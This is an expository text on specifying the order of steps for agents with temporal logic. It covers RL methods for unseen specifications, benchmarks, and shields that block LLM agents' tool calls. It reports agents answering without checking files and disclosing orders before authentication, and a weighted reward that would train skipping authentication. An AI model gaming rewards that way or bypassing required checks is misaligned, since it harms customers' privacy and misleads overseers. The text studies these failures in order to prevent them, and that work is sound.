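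Rare violations can also do harm when each run has a deadline. If a policy has a 10⁻⁸ chance per step of opening a record too early, the chance of a violation in a 1,000-step conversation is about 1 in 100,000. But 10,000 copies of the agent, each taking a million steps a day, will commit about 100 violations a day. A few million steps of training would probably not include even one. A designer who needs to prevent such violations can have the software refuse to open the record before authentication, instead of relying on the agent to learn the rule.

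## Training one agent to follow specifications it has not seen

Each agent described so far has learned to satisfy one specification. Abate, De Giacomo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Semantically Labelled Automata for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with LTL Instructions* that even a minor change to the specification, such as different items for a warehouse robot to collect, means training the agent again. With 12 possible events, there are 1,320 sequences of three different events and 95,040 sequences of five, so training a separate agent for each is impractical.

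The alternative is to train a single policy that takes both the state and the specification as input. Each training episode uses a newly sampled task, and the aim is a high average probability of satisfying the specification. After training, a user can give the agent a formula it has never seen, and the agent follows it without further training.

A state number such as "state 2" means something different in every automaton, so the policy cannot use it as input. The methods below differ mainly in what they use instead.

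### Rewriting the formula after each event

Vaezipoor, Li and colleagues (2021), in *LTL2Action*, give the policy the formula itself. After each step, software rewrites the formula so that it describes what remains to be done, an operation known as progression. If σ is the set of events that are true at the step, the rules are:

- An event p becomes "true" if it is in σ and "false" otherwise.
- For ¬φ, φ ∧ ψ and φ ∨ ψ, the software rewrites the parts and keeps the sign.
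- X φ becomes φ.
- φ U ψ becomes ψ′ ∨ (φ′ ∧ (φ U ψ)), where φ′ and ψ′ are the rewritten parts.

F φ is short for "true U φ", so it becomes φ′ ∨ F φ.

Take the task "coffee, then mail, then office" in its sequence reading, F(coffee ∧ F(mail ∧ F office)). When the agent gets the coffee, the rules give

F(mail ∧ F office) ∨ F(coffee ∧ F(mail ∧ F office)).

Any run that satisfies the right-hand part also satisfies the left-hand part, so the software drops the right-hand part. If the agent passes the mail room before it has coffee, the whole run looks like this:

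| Event | Formula after rewriting |
|---|---|
| mail | F(coffee ∧ F(mail ∧ F office)) |
| coffee | F(mail ∧ F office) |
| mail | F office |
| office | true |

The early visit to the mail room changes nothing, because this reading allows it. To forbid it, the designer can write

(¬mail ∧ ¬office) U (coffee ∧ (¬office U (mail ∧ F office))),

which becomes "false" at the first event.

Each remaining formula serves as an automaton state. The agent receives 1 when the formula becomes "true" and −1 when it becomes "false", and the run ends in either case. Vaezipoor and colleagues proved that a policy that sees only the current state and the remaining formula can do as well as one that sees the whole history. Because nobody has to write a separate reward for each task, they could draw training tasks from a set of more than 5 × 10³⁹.

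Maximizing this reward does not always maximize the probability of satisfying the formula. Suppose the best attempt at a task succeeds in 40% of runs and breaks the formula in the other 60%. Without discounting, its expected return is −0.2, so the agent does better by standing still, which earns 0 and never satisfies the formula. The agent also can't learn formulas such as G F charging from this reward, because no finite run makes them true or false.

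A neural network turns the remaining formula into a list of numbers for the policy. Vaezipoor and colleagues got the best results with a graph neural network, which follows the formula's structure from single events up to the outermost operator. They tested it on a 49-square grid with 12 letters, each in two random places. The agents trained on tasks with up to three nested stages, each with letters to reach and letters to avoid. On tasks with up to six stages, the graph network's average total reward stayed at 0.98 out of a maximum of 1. With a network that reads the formula as a string of symbols, the average fell from 0.89 to 0.42. When the formula was not rewritten, the same kind of network averaged only 0.32 on the training tasks and about 0 on the longer ones.

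### When the nearest sub-goal is the wrong one

A simpler approach, used in GCRL-LTL (Qiu et al., 2023), is to train the policy on single sub-goals and leave the order to a planner. The policy takes one event as input and learns to bring it about. For a new formula, software builds the automaton and uses learned weights to search it for the best path. It then gives the policy the events on that path one at a time, so the agent can bring about familiar events in a new order without retraining.

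The weakness is that the policy is not told what comes after the current sub-goal. Vaezipoor and colleagues illustrate this with two rooms whose doors lock behind the agent. One room has a blue and a red square, the other a blue and a green square. The task is either "blue, then red" or "blue, then green", with equal probability. Both tasks begin with the instruction "go to blue". If the policy enters the room with the red square with probability q, it succeeds with probability q on the first task and 1 − q on the second, so its average success rate is 50% whatever q is.

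Hierarchical learning for reward machines had the same flaw when it sent the agent to the wrong coffee machine, but that mistake only made the route longer. Searching the automaton does not help either, because the automaton for "blue, then green" has only one route to success and does not distinguish between the two blue squares the agent must choose from.

The remedy is to give the policy the later steps as input. LTL2Action, which gives it the whole remaining formula, obtained the maximum reward in the two rooms. *Generalizing LTL Instructions via Future Dependent Options* (2022) trains a policy for each sub-goal and also gives that policy the remaining sub-goals as input.

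### Sequences of events to reach and avoid

Jackermeier and Abate (2024), in *DeepLTL*, also show the policy the later steps, but as a sequence instead of a formula. Each element of the sequence lists events to reach and events to avoid. The method works as follows:

1. In training, software generates random sequences, at first with one element and later with up to three. The agent receives 1 for completing the sequence and −1 for causing an event it should avoid.
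2. For a new formula, software builds a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton and lists every path from the current state to a cycle that the automaton accepts.
3. It turns each path into a sequence. Events that move the automaton along the path are the ones to reach, and events that move it elsewhere are the ones to avoid.
4. A learned value function estimates how well the policy would do on each sequence. The agent follows the best one until the automaton changes state, and then the software chooses again.

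The sequence for the strict version of the office task is to reach coffee while avoiding mail and the office, then reach mail while avoiding the office, and then reach the office. The policy receives all three elements at once, so it can learn to prefer a coffee machine near the mail room.

An agent that chooses between sequences by their value also accounts for the events it must avoid. In one test, a robot had to reach a green or a yellow zone without first touching a blue one, and also visit a magenta zone. The layout made green the riskier choice. GCRL-LTL planned its route without considering blue, headed for green and succeeded in 9.2% of runs. LTL2Action succeeded in 50.2% and DeepLTL in 79.6%.

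DeepLTL's success rates ranged from 86 to 100% on 16 more complex formulas in three environments. It also visited 12 letters in a given order in 98% of runs, although its training sequences had at most three elements. When it had to reach six letters in order and avoid a different letter before each, it succeeded in 95% of runs, compared with 62% for GCRL-LTL and 13% for LTL2Action.

Jackermeier and Abate discount every step, so the agent prefers faster routes even if they slightly reduce the probability of satisfying the specification. A designer who cares only about the order might not want this trade-off, as with the shortcut past the decorations. Jackermeier and Abate describe how to use eventual discounting instead but did not test it.

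DeepLTL treats every combination of events as a separate goal, and 12 events have 4,096 combinations. *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* (2025) instead describes each step with a Boolean formula. A policy that has learned to achieve a and b separately can then achieve a ∧ b.

### Turning the automaton into numbers

RAD-embeddings (Yalcinkaya and colleagues, 2024) uses a graph neural network to convert the whole automaton into a list of numbers, called an embedding, which is given to the policy. The network first trains on randomly generated automata. Jackermeier and Abate compared RAD-embeddings with DeepLTL in the environment with coloured zones. On small automata the two had similar success rates, including on a task that LTL cannot express, which required an even number of visits to one zone before a visit to another. On two automata with 15 and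 19 states, RAD-embeddings succeeded in about 65% of runs and DeepLTL in about 93%.

DeepLTL has difficulty with large automata because it lists every path before the agent takes its first step. SemLTL, the method of Abate and colleagues, avoids this by building only the states that the run enters. Each state's label includes the remaining formula, obtained by the same rewriting as in LTL2Action, and SemLTL computes the policy's input from this label.

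Part of the input measures how much progress each event would make. The software replaces each temporal part of the formula with a variable and calculates the share of true-or-false combinations that satisfy the result. For F coffee ∧ F mail, one combination in four satisfies it, so the share is 0.25. After coffee, the formula becomes F mail and the share rises to 0.5. The input contains the change in share for each event, which is +0.25 for coffee or mail and 0 for office.

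These numbers cover only the next event, so they would fail in the two locked rooms. SemLTL therefore adds a number for each pair of events p and q that measures how often q appears among the events still needed after p. Abate and colleagues tested this with one-way conveyor belts leading to two rooms, where the agent had to fetch a parcel and then either a hammer or a wrench. The agent succeeded half the time without the second set of numbers and learned the optimal policy with them.

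The second set records which events are still needed, but not their order. "Coffee, mail, office" and "coffee, office, mail" therefore have the same two sets until the agent has the coffee. If the right coffee machine depends on whether the mail or the office comes next, the agent would have to guess.

The table gives success rates on the letter grid. An attempt timed out if the method produced no action within 600 seconds.

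| Type of formula | Automaton states | LTL2Action | DeepLTL | SemLTL | States SemLTL built |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test formulas from earlier work | 9 | 67% | 98% | 98% | 4 |
| New letter to avoid at each stage | 233 | 57% | timed out | 99% | 5 |
| Same letter to avoid throughout | 1,072 | 12% | timed out | 91% | 7 |
| Reach a goal and respond to triggers on the way | 300 | 74% | timed out | 100% | 3 |

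DeepLTL had earlier succeeded in 98% of runs on a formula whose automaton has 656 states, so the number of states alone does not explain the timeouts. The number of paths the software has to list matters more.

### One sub-goal at a time

*One Subgoal at a Time* (Guo, Işık and colleagues, 2025) goes back to showing the policy only the current sub-goal and the events to avoid. Unlike GCRL-LTL, its method, GenZ-LTL, treats avoidance as a hard constraint instead of a penalty to weigh against progress, because an agent that causes a forbidden event can never satisfy the formula afterwards. GenZ-LTL learns a second value function that predicts the worst violation ahead. The agent must avoid a violation wherever it still can, and it maximizes the reward only within that limit.

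GenZ-LTL also simplifies the policy's input. A robot with a separate distance reading for each colour would normally have to learn to handle every combination of colours. GenZ-LTL merges the readings into two, one for the zone to reach and one for the nearest zone to avoid, so reaching red while avoiding blue becomes the same task for the policy as reaching green while avoiding yellow. If a sub-goal is unreachable, a timeout lets the agent switch to another that the formula allows.

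A longer formula therefore gives this policy more sub-goals of the same kind, so its inputs stay familiar. But GenZ-LTL still doesn't look beyond the current sub-goal. "Parcel, then hammer" and "parcel, then wrench" begin with the same sub-goal and nothing to avoid, so it couldn't distinguish them at the start and could not do better than 50% on the conveyor belts.

### SpecRLBench

Each of these methods came with its own test formulas. *SpecRLBench* (Guo, İşik and colleagues, 2026) compares five of them on a common benchmark with 19 environment variants. These include the letter grid, coloured zones for three kinds of simulated robot, and a robot arm that must reach or avoid coloured regions. Some variants have moving zones, camera images instead of distance readings, or several robots. Every method trained for 15 million steps.

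The main test used two groups of formulas. Those in the first group resemble the training tasks and have two or three sub-goals, while those in the second are unlike the training tasks and have five. One of the longer formulas for the zones is

¬g U ((b ∨ m) ∧ (¬g U (y ∧ F(b ∧ (¬y U (m ∧ F b)))))),

where the letters stand for green, blue, magenta and yellow.

The next table gives the results for the zones. The "expected" column is calculated from the first group's success rate, assuming that every sub-goal is equally likely to fail. It shows how much the success rate would drop if the longer formulas were harder only because of their length.

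| Method | Success, 2–3 sub-goals | Success, 5 sub-goals | Expected, 5 sub-goals | Violations, 5 sub-goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTL2Action | 58% | 4% | 35% | 40% |
| GCRL-LTL | 85% | 63% | 73% | 11% |
| RAD-embeddings | 92% | 69% | 85% | 15% |
| DeepLTL | 84% | 71% | 71% | 13% |
| GenZ-LTL | 98% | 96% | 96% | 1% |

Guo and colleagues attribute the drop to formulas whose automata or sub-goal sequences the policies had not seen in training. For DeepLTL and GenZ-LTL, length alone is enough to explain the drop. On the letter grid, DeepLTL fell from 83% to 70%, which again matches the calculation. Guo and colleagues' explanation better fits the methods that encode a whole formula or automaton. With the robot arm, RAD-embeddings fell from 96% to 75%, where length alone would give about 92%, and LTL2Action fell from 37% to 0%. LTL2Action did well on long formulas in 2021, but those tests lengthened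 one family of tasks at a time. These formulas mix "eventually" and "until" in new ways, which may account for the difference.

Running out of time was often a bigger problem than violating the formula. On the longer letter tasks, DeepLTL violated the formula in only 3% of runs but ran out of time in 27%. Violations were a bigger problem for some methods on tasks without an end. When the agent had to keep visiting five letters forever and never touch six others, GCRL-LTL violated the formula in 56% of runs, DeepLTL in 37% and GenZ-LTL in 3%. All the methods did worse with more complex robots, camera images or moving zones.

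GenZ-LTL's lead calls for some caution, because the same four researchers developed both the method and the benchmark. The environments also keep the readings for coloured zones separate from the robot's other readings, which makes it easy to merge the zone readings as GenZ-LTL does. More importantly for ordered tasks, the letter and zone environments have no locked doors or one-way belts. Going to the nearest target may take the agent extra steps, but it seldom makes the next target unreachable, so the benchmark hardly tests for the failure that LTL2Action, DeepLTL and SemLTL aim to prevent. It also does not include SemLTL.

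Success rates were lower when two robots had to be in the right zones at the same moment. With policies trained for a single robot, GenZ-LTL succeeded in 69% of runs, DeepLTL in 51% and GCRL-LTL in 44%. Some joint tasks need communication between the robots, which none of these methods provides. *SpecMAGIC* (2026) trains policies for teams by splitting specifications into sub-goals to reach and avoid. According to *SpecMAGIC*, an earlier method for teams generalizes poorly to new automata because its automaton embeddings come from a fixed distribution. This criticism fits the results for RAD-embeddings.

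### A new order or a new event

When the order of steps changes, a designer using a hand-written reward usually has to write new bonuses and penalties, check them for loopholes and retrain the agent. With the methods in this section, the designer writes a new formula, tries it on a few short traces and gives it to the same agent. A designer could also train one policy on many hand-written rewards, with a description of the task as input. But generating thousands of such rewards automatically requires a rule that turns any order of steps into a reward, so the order still has to be stated precisely.

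A general policy is somewhat less reliable than one trained for a single procedure. If a procedure rarely changes, a designer can train an agent on it alone until the agent succeeds often enough. A general policy may do well on most formulas but badly on the one the designer needs. DeepLTL, for example, succeeded in only 82% of runs on a short formula that required the agent to avoid five letters, reach a sixth and then a seventh. The designer therefore still has to test the agent on each new formula, though testing takes far fewer runs than training.

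This benefit also applies only to specifications that rearrange familiar events. If a company adds a manager's approval to a procedure, someone has to write a detector for the approval, and the agent has to learn how to obtain it. Vaezipoor and colleagues had some early success with unseen events when they described objects by their features instead of by arbitrary symbols, but SpecRLBench still lists adapting to new events as an open problem. Its environments also detect every event correctly, so its success rates don't reflect the detection errors that a robot with a camera would make.

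## Language-model agents that must follow a procedure

The order of steps can also matter for a language-model agent, which acts by calling software tools. Each run is a list of tool calls, and a specification is true or false of that list. Developers can use the specification as a reward during training, or as a check that blocks calls that would violate it while the agent runs.

### From a robot's path to a list of tool calls

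*AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) records each step of a run as the tool's name, the arguments the model passed to it, the result, and the step's position in the run. Detecting an event in a structured record like this is usually easier than detecting one in a robot's camera images, because the labelling function only has to compare names and values.

The rule "authenticate before reading the order" still has to be exact about what counts as authentication. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, write it for the retail tasks of τ-bench. Whenever the agent calls get_order_details for an order, it must already have called find_user_id_by_email, and three conditions must hold:

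- The lookup found a user.
- That user owns the requested order.
- The order exists.

This rule applies the precedence reading to each order separately. The second condition connects two steps through the order number, so authenticating one customer does not give access to another customer's order. The list of calls does not show who owns an order, so the software looks up the owner in the shop's database before each call. As printed, the rule covers only a lookup by email. The shop's policy also accepts a name and postcode, so a complete version would have to include that lookup too.

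In one test case, a customer named Sofia Li asked to return a digital camera and gave her order number. The agent immediately called get_order_details and disclosed the order details, although a second language model, DynaGuard, was checking its calls against the written policy. The return itself could still have been processed correctly.

Elkoussy and Perez found a similar gap between outcome and procedure when they asked agents where particular functions and classes were defined in open-source code. The agents could list directories and open files. With the default prompt, the open-weight model Qwen3.5-397B answered correctly in 49.7% of runs. The files it opened in those runs never contained everything it named in its answer. A reward for correct answers would therefore reinforce answering without looking. A rule that every name in the answer must come from an opened file catches this,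 but a refusal that names nothing also satisfies the rule, just as an agent that does nothing satisfies precedence.

### Rules, weights and a score

AgentLTL represents a procedure as a list of rules with weights. Its language includes the usual temporal operators and quantifiers, but its basic tests, such as "the agent called cite", apply to the whole trace wherever they appear in a formula. Under these definitions, "whenever the agent calls search, it eventually calls cite" is true even if the only call to cite came before the search. The order therefore has to come from two tests made for this purpose:

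- Before(a, b) is true if the first a comes before the first b, and false if either is missing. This is the ordered-completion reading.
- InOrder(a, b, c) is true if the trace contains a, later b and later c, whatever else it contains. This is the sequence reading.

The rules fall into six layers:

| Layer | What the rules require | Weight per rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The right branch, and not the forbidden one | 2 |
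| 2 | Arguments that the prompt determines | 1.5 |
| 3 | The full sequence of calls, using InOrder | 4 |
| 4 | The order of particular pairs of calls | 3 |
| 5 | The right number of calls to each tool | 3 |
| 6 | Exact arguments, including computed values | 1 |

The compliance score of a run is

C = 1 − (total weight of the violated rules) / (total weight of all rules).

A run that keeps every rule scores 1. Exact arguments have a low weight because one early arithmetic mistake can make all the later arguments wrong. Layers 3 to 5 together account for about 73% of the weight. The score needs no language model as a judge, so the same trace always gets the same score.

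To test the method, Elkoussy and Perez built a benchmark from 12 procedural patterns, such as loops, branches, and lists whose items the agent must process one by one. The tools are arithmetic functions with names like tool_a. For each task, a program runs the procedure and generates the correct trace and the rules, so nobody has to write them by hand.

### Training a small model on the score

Elkoussy and Perez then used the score to train Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a model with four billion parameters. The reward for a run is

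R = 0.5C + 0.25A + 0.25e⁻ᵈ.

A is 1 for a correct answer, 0.1 for a wrong number in the right format, and 0 otherwise. The distance d is a weighted count of the edits that turn the run into the correct trace. An extra call, a missing call or a call to the wrong tool adds 1 to d, and a call to the right tool with wrong arguments adds 0.5. For example, two calls with wrong arguments give d = 1 and reduce the last term from 0.25 to about 0.09.

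The training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), generated 16 attempts at each of 300 tasks and made the model more likely to produce the better attempts in each group. The tasks came from 15 simplified patterns, most of which needed three to seven calls. Training took about 317 hours on one GPU.

| Test tasks | Correct answers, before | Correct answers, after | Compliance, before | Compliance, after |
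|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training patterns, new values (83) | 4.8% | 67.5% | 0.564 | 0.850 |
| Training patterns, some with extra calls (100) | 12.0% | 46.0% | 0.619 | 0.769 |
| Unseen patterns (39) | 7.7% | 46.2% | 0.628 | 0.803 |
| Training patterns, new tool names (39) | 23.1% | 61.5% | 0.647 | 0.772 |
| Full benchmark (360) | 13.4% | 57.2% | 0.562 | 0.775 |

On the unseen patterns, correct answers rose from 3 to 18 out of 39. The gain was equally large with new tool names, so the model did not merely memorize which names follow one another. On the full benchmark, the average number of calls fell from 50.5 to 9.1. The original model had often cycled through the tools without making progress.

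The model still failed every task that combined nested loops with branches. Training made it worse on a simpler pattern of nested loops that was part of the training data, with correct answers falling from six out of seven to one and compliance from 0.956 to 0.560. Elkoussy and Perez suggest that the original model had passed almost vacuously, with short runs that never carried out the inner loop. That explanation fits the figures poorly, because such runs would break the rules on sequence and number of calls, which carry most of the weight, and six of the seven answers were correct before training. The size of the drop is uncertain with only seven tasks, but a reward for following procedures can evidently make a model worse at a procedure it already handled well.

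The experiment used one small model and artificial tools that never fail. The reward combined three parts, so the results do not separate the effect of the rules from that of correct answers or closeness to the correct trace. The distance term also assumes only one correct trace. If a procedure lets the agent check stock and price in either order, a run that swaps the two checks relative to the reference trace has a distance of 2, which reduces the distance term from 0.25 to 0.03 even though the run follows the procedure. Leaving this term out, or computing the distance to the nearest acceptable trace, would avoid this penalty.

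### When other credit outweighs the order

A weighted score turns the specification back into a single number, so an agent can make up for breaking a rule by earning credit for other things, as with partial credit in control tasks.

Suppose a refund requires three calls: authenticate, read the order, refund. A rule set in the style of AgentLTL has one rule for the whole sequence, two for neighbouring pairs, three for the number of calls, two for arguments given in the request, and three for exact arguments. The total weight is 4 + 6 + 9 + 3 + 3 = 25. The table gives the reward for four runs, assuming that every call the agent makes has the right arguments:

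| Run | Final answer | C | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| authenticate, read, refund | correct | 1 | 1 |
| read, authenticate, refund | correct | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| read, authenticate, read, refund | correct | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| no calls; the agent turns the customer away | counted as wrong | 0 | 0.04 |

In the third run, the agent reads the order before authenticating anyone, but it still satisfies the rule with the highest weight because InOrder accepts the second read of the order. The agent loses points only for one pair being out of sequence and for the extra call.

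The first run earns the most, so the trade-off matters only when a perfect run is impossible. Suppose a customer cannot say which email address belongs to the account, but the order record shows it. The agent can read the record, authenticate with that address, and issue the refund, which earns 0.64. Turning the customer away, as the rule requires, earns 0.04. GRPO compares attempts at the same task, so it would train the agent to read the record first. Elkoussy and Perez generate separate rules for each task, which avoids this case, but a company that scores every conversation with one set of rules would face it.

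A designer can prevent this by setting the whole reward to 0 whenever a run breaks a rule that must never be broken. Turning the customer away then gets a higher reward than reading the record early. The weights can still give partial credit for everything else, but a model that breaks the rule in nearly every run will get little guidance at first.

Results for existing models show that breaking the required order may reduce the total reward only slightly. Elkoussy and Perez tested Qwen3.5-397B on their benchmark without training it or blocking any of its calls. It had an average compliance score of 0.909 and answered 98.9% of tasks correctly, but it satisfied only 62.2% of the sequence rules. On these averages, the first two parts of the reward total 0.70 out of a possible 0.75. DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered 94.4% of tasks correctly and satisfied 15.3% of the sequence rules. Elkoussy and Perez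 attribute many of these failures to models skipping calls or batching calls that they should make one after another. Batching may be harmless when the calls are independent, but an agent that requests authentication and the order record together does not wait to learn whether the authentication succeeded.

### Blocking calls with a shield

For a rule that must hold in every run, the developer can block the forbidden call instead of penalizing it, using what RL calls a shield. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) introduced shields to keep an agent within a temporal-logic specification during and after training. In the paper, a shield can be placed before the agent, where it provides a list of safe actions to choose from, or after the agent, where it replaces any unsafe action the agent chooses. In both cases the shield should interfere as little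 as possible, so that the agent can follow any safe policy.

Their shield enforces safety specifications. Every trace that violates such a specification does so at an identifiable point, after which no continuation can repair it. Two examples are "the water tank never holds less than one litre" and "whenever a valve opens, it stays open for at least three seconds".

Waiting to block the last action before a violation may be too late. For example, a car heading for a cliff has to brake long before the edge. Alshiekh and colleagues treat the problem as a game between the agent and its environment. Their shield blocks any action after which the environment could force a violation, whatever the agent did next. The designer needs a model of the environment to compute the shield, but a coarse one is enough if it includes everything that could happen in the real environment.

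The rule "authenticate before reading the order" is much easier to enforce. The agent would break it at the first call that tries to read an order without authentication, and the software can refuse that call. To do this, the software needs only the automaton's current state and the proposed call, so it doesn't have to predict what the customer will do.

A shield must look ahead when a procedure combines prohibitions with duties. Suppose the agent must send a confirmation after every refund and may not send anything after closing the case. Closing the case right after a refund breaks neither rule immediately, but it makes the confirmation impossible. A shield that looks ahead blocks the closing call until the agent has sent the confirmation.

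A shield can also be easier to change than a trained policy because, as *Follow the STARs* (2025) notes, the shield treats the existing policy as a black box. The review *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes how to compute shields and combine them with learning, and what drawbacks this can have.

### Two shields for tool calls

Agent-C, the system by Kamath and colleagues, checks each tool call before it runs. It adds the proposed call to the trace and uses a logic solver to determine whether any continuation could still satisfy the specification. If none could, Agent-C discards the call and has the model generate another. With open-weight models, it can restart generation from the beginning of the tool's name. Commercial models don't provide the access to token probabilities that this requires, so Agent-C has to prompt them again.

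For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the share of runs that followed the policy rose from 77.4% to 100%. These figures cover 165 ordinary tasks and 34 in which a simulated customer tries to get the agent to break the rules. The next table shows the ordinary tasks separately. A task counts as completed only if the agent also followed the policy.

| Ordinary tasks | Followed policy, no shield | Followed policy, Agent-C | Completed, no shield | Completed, Agent-C |
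|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93.0% | 100% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% | 100% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, retail | 23.5% | 100% | 11.3% | 42.1% |

The 100% follows largely from the design, because Agent-C blocks violations of the same rules that the test measures. The completion rates are more informative. Blocking did not make these agents less useful, and it helped the small model a great deal. However, even Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed fewer than half of the airline tasks. With Qwen3-32B, the checks increased the average time for an ordinary task from 333 to 480 seconds.

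In *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026) describe ContrAgent, a shield they built on software from Sponsio Labs, a company two of them belong to. Each rule is a contract with two parts, an assumption about the environment and a guarantee about the agent. For example, a contract might assume that the policy service supplies valid authorizations and guarantee that the agent issues no refund before an approval and none above $42. If the agent proposes a refund of $50, ContrAgent rejects the call and returns the reason. Separating the two parts lets an operator see whether the agent or its environment was at fault.

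Xiao and colleagues tested ContrAgent with Gemini 2.5 Flash on SOPBench, a benchmark of operating procedures in seven areas such as banking and healthcare. "Success" is the share of permitted tasks the agent completed, and "safety" is the share of forbidden tasks it did not carry out.

| Method | Success | Safety | Extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model without the procedure | 91% | 32% | – |
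| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.9 s |
| Second model judges each call | 24% | 98% | 1.3 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.1 s |

The rise in safety from 32% to 98% overstates the advantage over ordinary practice, because the first agent was not given the procedure. The same model with the procedure in its prompt already reached 94%, but it refused too often, especially as the number of conditions grew. It completed only 18% of permitted tasks with ten or more conditions, while ContrAgent's success rate was at least 77% for every number of conditions.

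Safety also depended more on the quality of the model when the procedure was in the prompt. With Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a weaker model, safety fell to 45% with the prompt but stayed at 98% with ContrAgent. In healthcare, however, success with ContrAgent fell from 90% to 83% because the agent did not try again after receiving the message about a blocked call, although it could have.

### What blocking cannot make happen

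A shield can enforce "never B before A" by refusing every call that would violate that rule. Ordered completion also requires that A and B both happen, which a shield cannot ensure because no call violates that requirement. The agent can still do a missing step later until the run ends, and by then there are no calls left to block.

Setting a deadline does not let the software force the agent to act. If the agent must send a confirmation within three calls of a refund, the software can detect a violation when the third call passes without one, but refusing further calls does not send the confirmation. When a rule names the very next action, ContrAgent rejects every other action until the agent makes the required call, but it cannot make the agent do so. For duties without a deadline, it reminds the agent at the end of the session and records a failure if the agent still does not act. Agent-C's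 proof of compliance covers only sessions that end properly, not those that end with calls still pending.

Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026), in *MENTOR*, therefore give the agent advice as well as blocking calls. In their main example, a company manual requires the agent to check the distance before booking a trip. The rule uses "weak until" and applies to each route separately:

¬(train booked ∨ flight booked) W distance checked.

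Other rules forbid flights under 500 kilometres and allow business class only if the trip is urgent and no economy seat is available. A further rule requires a successful booking before the agent finishes. A traveller wants to go from Toronto to Chicago in business class but gives no urgent reason:

1. The agent tries to book a train. MENTOR blocks the call, quotes the rule and suggests checking the distance first.
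2. The agent checks the distance, which is 700 kilometres. MENTOR allows this and reminds the agent that the booking is still open.
3. The agent tries to book a business-class flight. MENTOR blocks the call and suggests the same flight in economy.
4. The agent books the economy flight, so it may now finish.

MENTOR finds the suggestions by turning the rules into a game like the one for ordinary shields, using the method from *Follow the STARs*. At each stage it marks unsafe calls and those that bring an open duty closer to completion. While a duty is open, it also refuses the call that would end the run, up to a preset number of calls. With open-weight models, it can raise the probability of a helpful call while the model is writing, but the model may still make a different one.

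Anand and colleagues ran every task five times and counted it as solved only if all five runs succeeded. On one set of travel tasks adapted from an airline benchmark, MENTOR raised GPT-5.4 mini's rate from 34% to 61%. On retail tasks, it raised Claude Haiku 4.5's rate only from 23% to 26%. They also compared MENTOR with AgentSpec, a system that blocks calls without suggesting the next one, and used the same drafting process to write the rules for both. With Gemma 4 as the agent, the retail rate was 16% without a guard, 19% with AgentSpec and 40% with MENTOR. Part of this gap may arise because AgentSpec interpreted text using fixed keywords, while MENTOR used a language model. Agents whose guard only blocked calls often repeated the call that had just been blocked.

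Training addresses the same gap by making the agent better at completing the steps, and it can be combined with a shield. If the shield also runs during training, as Alshiekh and colleagues proposed, an agent cannot earn 0.64 by reading the order first, because that call fails. The reward is then needed only to train the agent to finish the task, which blocking calls cannot do.

### Drafting the rules from a manual

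Companies usually write their procedures in employee manuals, so someone has to translate the text into rules. People often get such translations wrong, as the experiments with students and researchers showed. Language models can help with a first draft.

Kamath and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write the retail rules for Agent-C from the policy text. The draft contained some redundant checks, but Qwen3-8B followed the policy and completed tasks at the same rates as with handwritten rules. ContrAgent restricts the rule-writing model more by having it write a formula with placeholders, which software then fills from a fixed list of tests, such as "the agent calls this tool" or "this argument is below a limit". The formula is then translated back into English so that a person can review it. The software also checks whether all the rules can be satisfied at once, which can reveal that one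 rule requires a call that another forbids.

MENTOR adds test traces, like those a designer can use to distinguish the readings of "a before b". One model translates the manual into rules. A second writes the traces and uses the manual to label each one acceptable or unacceptable. A program evaluates the rules on these traces and reports any results that differ from the labels. The first model can then correct the rules or dispute a label, and a third model settles any remaining disputes.

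If both models misread an ambiguous sentence in the same way, they will agree on a wrong rule and no test will reveal it, so a person who knows the procedure should still decide some of the cases. Anand and colleagues used Claude Opus 5 to draft the rules, and compliance dropped when they used weaker models. The rules need to be drafted only once per manual, since the same rules then serve every task.

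Some requirements do not fit into rules about tool calls. MENTOR needs another language model to interpret requests and free-text results, which brings back the risk of a wrong label. If that model labels "I'd like to arrive rested" as an urgent reason, the shield may allow business class. MENTOR also checks only tool calls, not what the agent writes, and Anand and colleagues say that it is not suitable for tasks that require talking with people. For example, a support agent that already has an order in its context could disclose the order's details in a message without making another tool call.

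### What blocking costs

Blocking a call can make an agent stray from its task. Elkoussy and Perez tested two ways of enforcing the AgentLTL rules on seven models. With warnings, the software blocks a call that breaks a rule and explains why, but lets it through if the agent immediately repeats it unchanged. With forced stops, it blocks the call and ends the run after three violations of the same rule.

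| Model | Sequence rules kept: no blocking | With warnings | With forced stops | Correct answers: no blocking | With warnings | With forced stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 11% | 51% | 43% | 33% | 30% | 28% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 29% | 91% | 74% | 51% | 91% | 50% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 69% | 71% | 69% | 43% | 40% | 42% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 12% | 76% | 35% | 56% | 79% | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 62% | 78% | 91% | 99% | 84% | 91% |
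| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 15% | 66% | 64% | 94% | 71% | 64% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 45% | 77% | 63% | 83% | 77% | 60% |

Warnings improved the order of steps for every model. They also raised the share of correct answers by an average of 1.9 percentage points, but only because two models improved a lot. The other five gave fewer correct answers than before.

Elkoussy and Perez describe forced stops as the worst setting for four of the seven models, but in their table of overall compliance scores, forced stops come last for only three. All seven models gave fewer correct answers with forced stops than without blocking. A forced stop prevents a model from correcting its mistake later in the run.

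The software also seems to have enforced stricter rules than the printed ones. By definition, an early call cannot permanently violate InOrder, because the agent can always start the sequence again. Yet with warnings, the software intervened 62,811 times over sequence rules and never over the order of pairs, which an early call can permanently violate. Some answers may therefore have been lost because the software blocked runs that could still have satisfied the procedure. A designer can avoid this by blocking only when no continuation would be acceptable, as Agent-C does.

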